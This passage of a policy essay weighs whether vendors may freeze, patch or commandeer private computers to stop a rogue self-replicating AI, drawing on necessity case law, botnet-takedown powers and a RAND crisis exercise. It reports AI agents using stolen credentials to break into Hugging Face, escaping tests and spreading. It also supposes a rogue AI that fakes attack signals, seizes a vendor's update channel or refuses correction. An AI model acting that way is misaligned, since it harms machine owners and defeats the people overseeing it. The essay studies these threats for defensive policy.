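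This doesn't refute Quong, because the means principle identifies one especially serious wrong and doesn't rule out others. But the classification still matters on Quong's theory. According to Parry, Quong thinks that people defending themselves may give extra weight to their own interests, and so may sometimes harm innocent people, as long as they don't use those people. A hospital under attack might appeal to this to justify filling a stranger's computer, but a vendor protecting other people, with no comparable interest of its own at stake, could not.

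A defender therefore has to ask two questions:

- Does the defence depend on the machine?
- Does the owner lose its use or control?

A defender takes something from a machine's owner when the owner loses use or control of it, even if the machine contributes nothing to the defence. Making the defence depend on the machine counts as using it, whether or not the owner notices. Both require the owner's agreement or some other justification. The loss may be small, such as a two-minute interruption for a patch. It becomes serious when the owner can't end the interruption and it either lasts a long time or comes when they need the machine urgently.

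Courts have sometimes treated denying property to an enemy more leniently than using it. In December 1941, American troops destroyed oil companies' storage depots in Manila as Japanese forces approached. The army later paid for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but not for the depots. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed nothing for the depots, because the army had destroyed them to keep them from the enemy. Two justices dissented, arguing that the public should bear the cost when the government takes someone's property for the common good.

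The dissenters' view seems fairer for computers. Ruth can't use her laptop whether the vendor wanted it for itself or only to keep it from an AI. The Japanese were also about to capture the depots, whereas a rogue AI might never have reached Ruth's laptop.

### Three ways to fill a graphics card

Suppose the vendor's program reserves memory on Ruth's card only while she isn't using the card, and releases the memory when she opens a game. This is close to a patch, because the defence doesn't depend on her card and she loses almost nothing, as long as she can also turn the program off. The words "to keep your device secure" might not cover such a program, because few people have heard of one, but most owners would probably agree to it if the vendor explained it.

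It is also the easiest version for an AI to defeat, because the program has to guess whether a request for memory comes from Ruth. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. An AI with Ruth's password could ask for the memory just as she would. The vendor could make the program release memory only when someone touched the keyboard, but then a video that Ruth had set to process overnight might fail.

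The vendor could solve this problem by holding the memory for three weeks, whoever asked for it. The defence still wouldn't depend on the card, but Ruth would lose the spare capacity she keeps for demanding work. The vendor would be in the same position as the neighbour with the sandbags, and her agreement to malware protection wouldn't cover what it had done. If her laptop endangered other people, the vendor should at least give her the choice of taking it offline and keeping full use of her card.

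Now suppose that the vendor keeps the memory and runs its attack detector there. The detector needs a machine to run on, so the vendor is commandeering Ruth's card as well as shutting her out of it. The vendor might say that she is no worse off, since she couldn't use the memory anyway and useful work is better than none. This argument has some merit. If the vendor was justified in shutting her out, the detector only adds to her electricity use and perhaps exposes her to some risk.

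But holding memory on Ruth's machine to keep it from a rogue AI doesn't entitle the vendor to use it, just as police who impound a car to keep it from a thief may not use it as a patrol car. Once the vendor benefits from holding the memory, it has a reason to keep it after the danger has passed, and Ruth has less reason to trust its judgement about when that is. If the vendor wants to run the detector in that memory, it should ask her separately, and her answer should not change when it releases the memory.

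### The cost of acting early

Denial works best before the AI arrives, but at that point nobody knows which machines it would capture. Suppose a vendor freezes a million machines for three days, and the AI would otherwise have taken 2 percent of them. The freeze saves 20,000 machines, while the owners of the other 980,000 lose a total of 2.94 million machine-days of use, even though the AI would not have taken their machines.

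The vendor can reply that nobody could have known in advance which 2 percent of machines the AI would take. As far as anyone knew, every owner had a one in 50 chance of losing a machine, so protection was worthwhile even for owners whose machines the AI would not have taken, just as fire insurance is worthwhile for people whose houses never burn down. Predicting which machines are at risk will also get harder, because Air and colleagues expect self-replicating AI to run on cheaper and more accessible hardware with each generation.

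The reply is right about what the vendor could know, but it doesn't show that a three-day freeze was in the owners' interests. If a takeover would deprive an owner of a machine for 30 days, a 2 percent chance of it is an expected loss of 0.6 days, or about 14 hours. Owners thinking only of themselves would accept a freeze shorter than that and refuse one of three days. To justify the longer freeze, the vendor has to cite the harm that 20,000 captured machines could do to other people. That harm might be great enough, but the comparison with insurance then fails, because people buy insurance by choice and mainly to protect themselves.

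Acting before an attack isn't wrong in itself. Alexander, in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, points out that all self-defence is pre-emptive, because people use force before the act they want to prevent. But people defending themselves use force against an attacker, while the owners of frozen machines aren't attacking anyone and are more like healthy people in quarantine.

Epidemiology also suggests how a vendor could freeze fewer machines. Flowerday and colleagues use the effective reproduction number, the average number of machines that each infectious one infects under current conditions. When it is below one, an outbreak tends to shrink. In a more contagious attack, each captured machine might infect four others if none had any protection. To bring the number below one, the vendor would then have to protect just over three machines in four. If 600,000 of the million already have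 a patch, it needs to freeze only a little over 150,000 of the remaining 400,000.

This calculation assumes every machine is equally likely to infect any other. On real networks, a few systems that handle logins or distribute software can cause much of the spread, so Flowerday and colleagues recommend protecting those first and treat reproduction numbers as rough guides. Freezing only some machines may also be unfair, since 150,000 owners would lose the use of theirs partly to protect 250,000 who kept theirs. The vendor could reduce the unfairness by freezing volunteers' machines first and paying those owners for the lost time.

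The attack might also never come. Ortutay reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, said the agents that had escaped from tests "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them had been "extremely lax". A vendor that shared Amodei's worry would freeze machines sooner than one that agreed with Misra, and would more often do so on a false alarm.

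*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists false alarms as one way control can fail, because they erode trust and make people less likely to obey a justified order later. Owners who lost three days to a false alarm might turn off updates or remove their security software. A vendor could limit the damage by ending each freeze automatically after 14 hours unless it had found signs of the AI nearby. But an AI that knew about the limit could wait for the freeze to end, which is one reason Gruetzemacher recommends quick resets for accidents but not for hostile systems.

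## Acting without consent in an emergency

A vendor that freezes its customers' machines or fills their memory without asking has to argue that the emergency justified acting without their consent. Lawyers and moral philosophers both accept that people may sometimes use or destroy somebody else's property to prevent a much greater harm, a principle called necessity. They agree less about who should pay afterwards.

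### The hiker and the steamship

*Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg, 1977) describes a hiker caught in a blizzard who finds a locked, empty cabin. The hiker smashes a window, shelters inside for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the hiker is plainly justified but still owes the owner for the damage.

To explain how both can be true, Feinberg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson. People infringe a right when they do what it forbids, and they violate it only if they also act wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's property right without violating it. A rival view is that property rights, fully stated, never covered emergencies like this one. Feinberg replies that the owner would then deserve sympathy at most, whereas nearly everyone thinks the hiker owes the owner compensation. This reply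 isn't conclusive, because the debt might come from the benefit the hiker received. If a vendor borrowed Ruth's laptop in an emergency, somebody would owe her money on either explanation, though if the debt comes from the benefit, it might fall on the hospital she helped to protect.

Necessity differs from presumed consent because it would let the hiker break in even if the owner was known to hate trespassers. But it applies in far fewer situations. It covers the hiker, who will die outside, can't reach the owner and has nowhere else to go. A vendor can't yet claim necessity if it could still ask Ruth on her screen or rent servers instead.

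The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm hit. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw it against the dock. The court ruled that the crew had acted prudently, but that the shipowner had to pay $500 because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. Two judges dissented because they considered the damage an unavoidable accident, and thought that someone who builds a dock and agrees to let a ship moor there accepts that risk. The majority's reasoning fits borrowed machines better, because a vendor starts its program on purpose and Ruth never offered her laptop as a place to run other people's work.

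The court also cited a Vermont case in which a boat had tied up at a private dock without permission in bad weather. The dock owner's representative untied the boat, and the owner was liable for the damage when it drifted ashore. So an owner can lose the right to refuse in a real emergency. By the same reasoning, Ruth could do wrong by switching off a program that was protecting a hospital. But it is a lot to ask her to leave the program running if she has only the vendor's word that there is an emergency.

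### Destroying property and taking it for use

During a fire in San Francisco on December 24, 1849, John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, blew up a house to stop the flames from spreading. The owners, who were still carrying out their goods at the time, sued him, and a lower court awarded them $7,500. In *Surocco v. Geary*, the Supreme Court of California overturned the award in 1853. It reasoned that a house on fire, or close enough to spread the fire, becomes a danger that people may lawfully remove. Otherwise "one stubborn person might involve a whole city in ruin". The evidence also showed that the house would have burned down anyway.

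Lawyers call this public necessity. In a requisition, by contrast, the state takes property to use it and generally has to pay. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this difference in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), when it refused the oil companies compensation for their depots in Manila. Two older rulings had favoured owners, but the court said they concerned equipment that the army had taken for its own use.

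Cleaning an infected machine is like fighting the fire itself, and it is easier to justify than blowing up a house because the vendor tries to destroy only the intruder's code. Patching a machine against its owner's wishes is like hosing down a roof that sparks might reach. Erasing or freezing a healthy machine is closest to what Geary did, but *Surocco* gives vendors limited support for this because the house Geary blew up was certain to burn. If a vendor freezes a million machines when the AI would have taken only 2 percent of them, that is like blowing up 50 houses for every one in the fire's path. The ruling would support freezing machines that the AI was about to reach, but not freezing a whole country's machines just because the AI might reach some of them.

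Commandeering resembles requisition, because the defender wants the machine's services, but only a state can requisition. A vendor can claim only the kind of necessity that the hiker had, and would have to pay.

American courts seem too hard on people whose property the authorities destroy. Feinberg discusses another of Thomson's examples, in which an attacker drives at someone in a tank with an innocent child tied to the front. A defender who blows up the tank owes the attacker nothing, but has a strong obligation to the child's parents. Far less is at stake with Ruth's laptop, but she is innocent too. If a vendor destroys her files while stopping an AI that broke in, she has a good moral claim to compensation even if a court would refuse it. Her claim would be weaker if she had knowingly left the laptop open to attack. The Minnesota court likewise distinguished the dock from property that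 was itself the source of the danger.

### What governments may already do to private machines

American judges could once authorise searches only in their own districts, with few exceptions, so a botnet investigation might have needed warrants in all 94 districts. A 2016 amendment to Rule 41 of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* lets one judge approve a remote search of damaged computers across the country. The FBI used this power against the Exchange web shells and PlugX.

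In 2021, Germany gave its Federal Office for Information Security the power to order an internet provider with more than 100,000 customers to send cleaning commands to infected devices, if the provider is technically able to do so. Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025 that lets the police and the military enter computers involved in a serious attack and neutralise them.

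| | United States, Rule 41 | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which machines** | Computers that someone has damaged without authorisation, in five or more districts | Devices infected with a specific, named piece of malware | Computers involved in a serious attack, including hijacked ones |
| **Who approves** | A magistrate judge | The security office, with the agreement of the telecoms regulator and the data protection commissioner | An independent commission, in advance unless there is no time |
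| **What officials may do** | Search, seize and copy data | Have the provider remove the malware | Stop the attack, for example by deleting a program |
| **Power to use the machine to defend others** | None | None | None |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), Rule 41 allows officials to use remote access to search machines and "to seize or copy electronically stored information". The Justice Department treats deleting malware as a seizure. Running an attack detector on someone's router is neither a search nor a seizure of data, and the rule does not cover an uninfected laptop with a security hole.

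The rule also requires an investigation of a computer crime, and the statute it refers to applies to people and organisations. If no human had directed a rogue AI, a court might doubt there was a crime to investigate. Investigators could probably still get a warrant at first, because they would have to rule out a human culprit.

Japan's law comes closest to allowing the use of people's computers to protect others, because it lets the government obtain and analyse communications data from telecoms companies. This uses the companies' networks, but not their customers' computers. In the United States, the Communications Act lets the president take over radio stations in a national emergency, and telephone and cable facilities in a war or under threat of one, with just compensation to the owners. No court has decided whether these powers cover home Wi-Fi routers, which transmit by radio.

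Edgar argues in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (2024) that Rule 41 already stretches criminal law too far. The FBI uses Rule 41 warrants to repair victims' machines, not to catch criminals, and a judge grants them after hearing only from prosecutors. Edgar asks what would stop the government from using the same theory to delete file-sharing programs, or data that helps someone obtain an abortion.

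Edgar would replace the warrants with a dedicated law. It would let the government clean hijacked devices, as long as the operation didn't interfere with their legitimate functions or copy any other data. Courts could consult their own technical experts, and the government would have to report its mistakes to the courts. Such a law would exclude freezing or borrowing healthy machines. That seems right for botnets, but the government would have no lawful way to do either in a worse emergency.

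### RAND's simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises that RAND began in spring 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first half of each exercise, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

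In every run, the players wanted to shut down infected or vulnerable systems, and they thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. The government would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that had built and deployed the systems. It would also depend on network owners to find out what the AI was doing. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights when they considered building shutdown switches into large numbers of products.

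Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Smith and colleagues record no discussion of paying owners or of borrowing their machines. Four role-playing exercises can't show which measures would work, but they suggest that officials in a crisis would soon turn to the companies that already have access.

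### Why law-abiding defenders might lose

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts the common hope that well-behaved AI systems will protect the world from dangerous ones. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes argues that attacking may be easier than defending, that people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it act, and that responsible operators will be reluctant to use one aggressively. A company that respects the law and public opinion won't break into millions of strangers' routers, and neither will an AI that does as the company wishes, but an out-of-control AI isn't held back by law or public opinion.

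The Existential Risks Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, argues that a defensive AI has to obey the law in practice, because the people and companies that control it are liable for what it does. A hostile AI, by contrast, can spread to any server it hacks and pay people with stolen money.

Some evidence suggests that fear of liability holds defenders back. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that technology companies' lawyers worry about having to pay for damage from hasty patches. A footnote in the *Caltex* ruling repeats a story about the Great Fire of London in 1666. The Lord Mayor supposedly refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down for fear of being held liable for trespass, and half the city burned. Operators may also lack the nerve to act. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* makes this point about people in charge of a powerful AI, and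 adds that governments would be more willing to act but might start a nuclear war.

Vendors already have consent to patch and clean most customers' machines, so they are less constrained than they might seem from this argument. The law mainly stops them from entering unsupported devices, overriding owners who refuse, and borrowing users' processors. The Existential Risks Observatory notes that lawful defenders may also have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

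Defenders can also ask a court for more power. When it is reasonable, Rule 41 lets a judge hear sworn testimony instead of waiting for a written statement. Companies can go to court themselves, as Microsoft did to seize domains used by the TrickBot botnet. However, CSIS's *Civil Takedowns* argues that the legal framework for such cases is inadequate.

Byrnes could answer that a hearing is no use if the attack is over in hours, and that one gap may be enough. The Existential Risks Observatory also argues that strong defences elsewhere don't help if an attacker can win in a single area that is sufficient for a takeover. This is a serious answer, and unsupported routers could be such a gap.

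This doesn't mean that vendors should ignore the law. Byrnes's remedies are far more drastic: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that don't let people correct them, or building a worldwide defence system after a catastrophe. Byrnes considers all of these unlikely and warns that carrying them out imperfectly could be disastrous. Changing the law so that defenders can act quickly would be a more modest response.

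### Who may declare the emergency

A vendor could be wrong about when an emergency has begun, even though it is often the first to see an attack and could act on it fastest. In RAND's exercises, players couldn't tell at first whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible, and they favoured incompatible responses depending on which they blamed. Hugging Face didn't know in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into its servers. A rogue AI could also plant signs of an attack on hospital computers to trick the vendor into shutting them down.

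In *Surocco*, the Supreme Court of California said that people have to rely on their own judgement at the time about whether destroying a house is necessary, but that afterwards "the necessity must be clearly shown". This test works for a house because witnesses can see how far the fire went, but it works poorly for a million frozen laptops. If the AI never reaches them, the vendor can say that the freeze succeeded, and the owners may have no way to show that it was pointless.

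Vendors and governments can also use an emergency as a pretext. Sony cited security when it removed Linux from the PlayStation 3, and a vendor with emergency powers could give the same reason for removing a competitor's program. It could also be slow to end an emergency that gave it free use of its customers' processors. A government that expected a judge to refuse a warrant might press the vendor to declare an emergency instead.

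Emergency powers would also make an update channel more valuable to attackers. In June 2017, Russian military hackers used the update channel of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to spread the NotPetya malware, which ruined computers far beyond Ukraine, including many at the shipping company Maersk. If a vendor built an emergency mode that skipped staged releases and overrode owners' refusals, anyone who captured the channel would get that mode too. A rogue AI with control of the channel would no longer need to break into machines one at a time.

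A vendor might let an AI system inside its update channel declare the emergency so that it can respond faster, but that system could misread the evidence or be the AI that had gone rogue. Customers' machines would accept its commands in either case, because they would carry the vendor's genuine signature. A check by a second copy of the same model wouldn't help much if both copies had the same fault. Somebody outside the system has to be able to stop it, so even a friendly AGI would be a risky guardian if it refused correction.

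Waiting for a person to approve each step gives a fast worm time to spread, which is a reason to automate some steps. If the customer has already agreed to it, an AI can quarantine a hostile program or isolate a company's infected server immediately, without an emergency declaration. But the AI shouldn't be able to decide by itself to override owners' refusals.

### Settling authority and payment in advance

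New York had a law for such decisions when fire destroyed much of the city's business district in December 1835. It named the officials who could order buildings destroyed and provided compensation for the buildings' owners. After the mayor had several blown up, merchants who had lost goods inside sued him personally in New Jersey. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *American Print Works v. Lawrence* (1847). The court explained that private citizens could still destroy a building to stop a fire but would have to pay if they had misjudged the need, whereas the law made the named officials' judgement final. One of the judges doubted that any official would accept the job if bystanders "grown much wiser after" the event could make him pay for a mistake.

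A similar law could cover vendor access. It might name a small panel that includes a judge and is reachable at any hour. Only the panel could declare an emergency, and it would specify which machines the emergency covered, what vendors could do to them and when the permission expired. The vendor would hold the signing key, so the panel couldn't send code itself. An attacker would then have to capture both the panel and the vendor. Sekoia and the governments that used its PlugX server divided the work in a similar way. A vendor that acted without the panel would do so at its own risk.

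Critics could object that officials with a standing power will find reasons to use it. The Existential Risks Observatory raises the possibility of looser rules for defensive AI but concedes that such rules could themselves threaten people or make their lives worse. Short time limits and the technical review that Edgar recommends would reduce this danger but not remove it.

The panel might also be impossible to reach. Players in one of RAND's exercises pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The law should therefore include a rule for when nobody answers, and the safest is that vendors may take only the steps their customers have already accepted. Defenders would sometimes lose valuable time under this rule, but if vendors gained more power whenever the panel didn't answer, a rogue AI could give them that power by cutting the panel's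 phone lines.

Lawmakers would also have to decide who compensates the owners. The people who declare an emergency may hesitate, as the Lord Mayor did, if they have to pay, and may act too readily if nobody does. A fund financed by vendors and taxpayers could avoid both problems by paying owners at fixed rates, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. At $5 per machine per day, for example, freezing a million machines for three days would cost $15 million, and the panel would have to weigh that cost before it agreed. Vendors whose software flaws had let the AI in could pay a larger share.

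The New York law paid for buildings but not for the goods inside them. A fund that paid for days without a laptop but not for lost files would have the same defect. If the laptop belonged to an employer, the employee whose photographs were on it might get nothing. Five dollars a day would also be far too little for a hospital, so owners would need a way to claim for larger losses. Money can't make up for some harms, such as a delayed operation, which is a reason to exempt certain machines from any emergency order.

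Paying Ruth afterwards is no substitute for asking her first, so a vendor with a reserve of volunteers should use their machines before it asks the panel for anyone else's. It should then ask only for machines that the volunteers' machines can't replace, such as the routers through which an attack is reaching a hospital.
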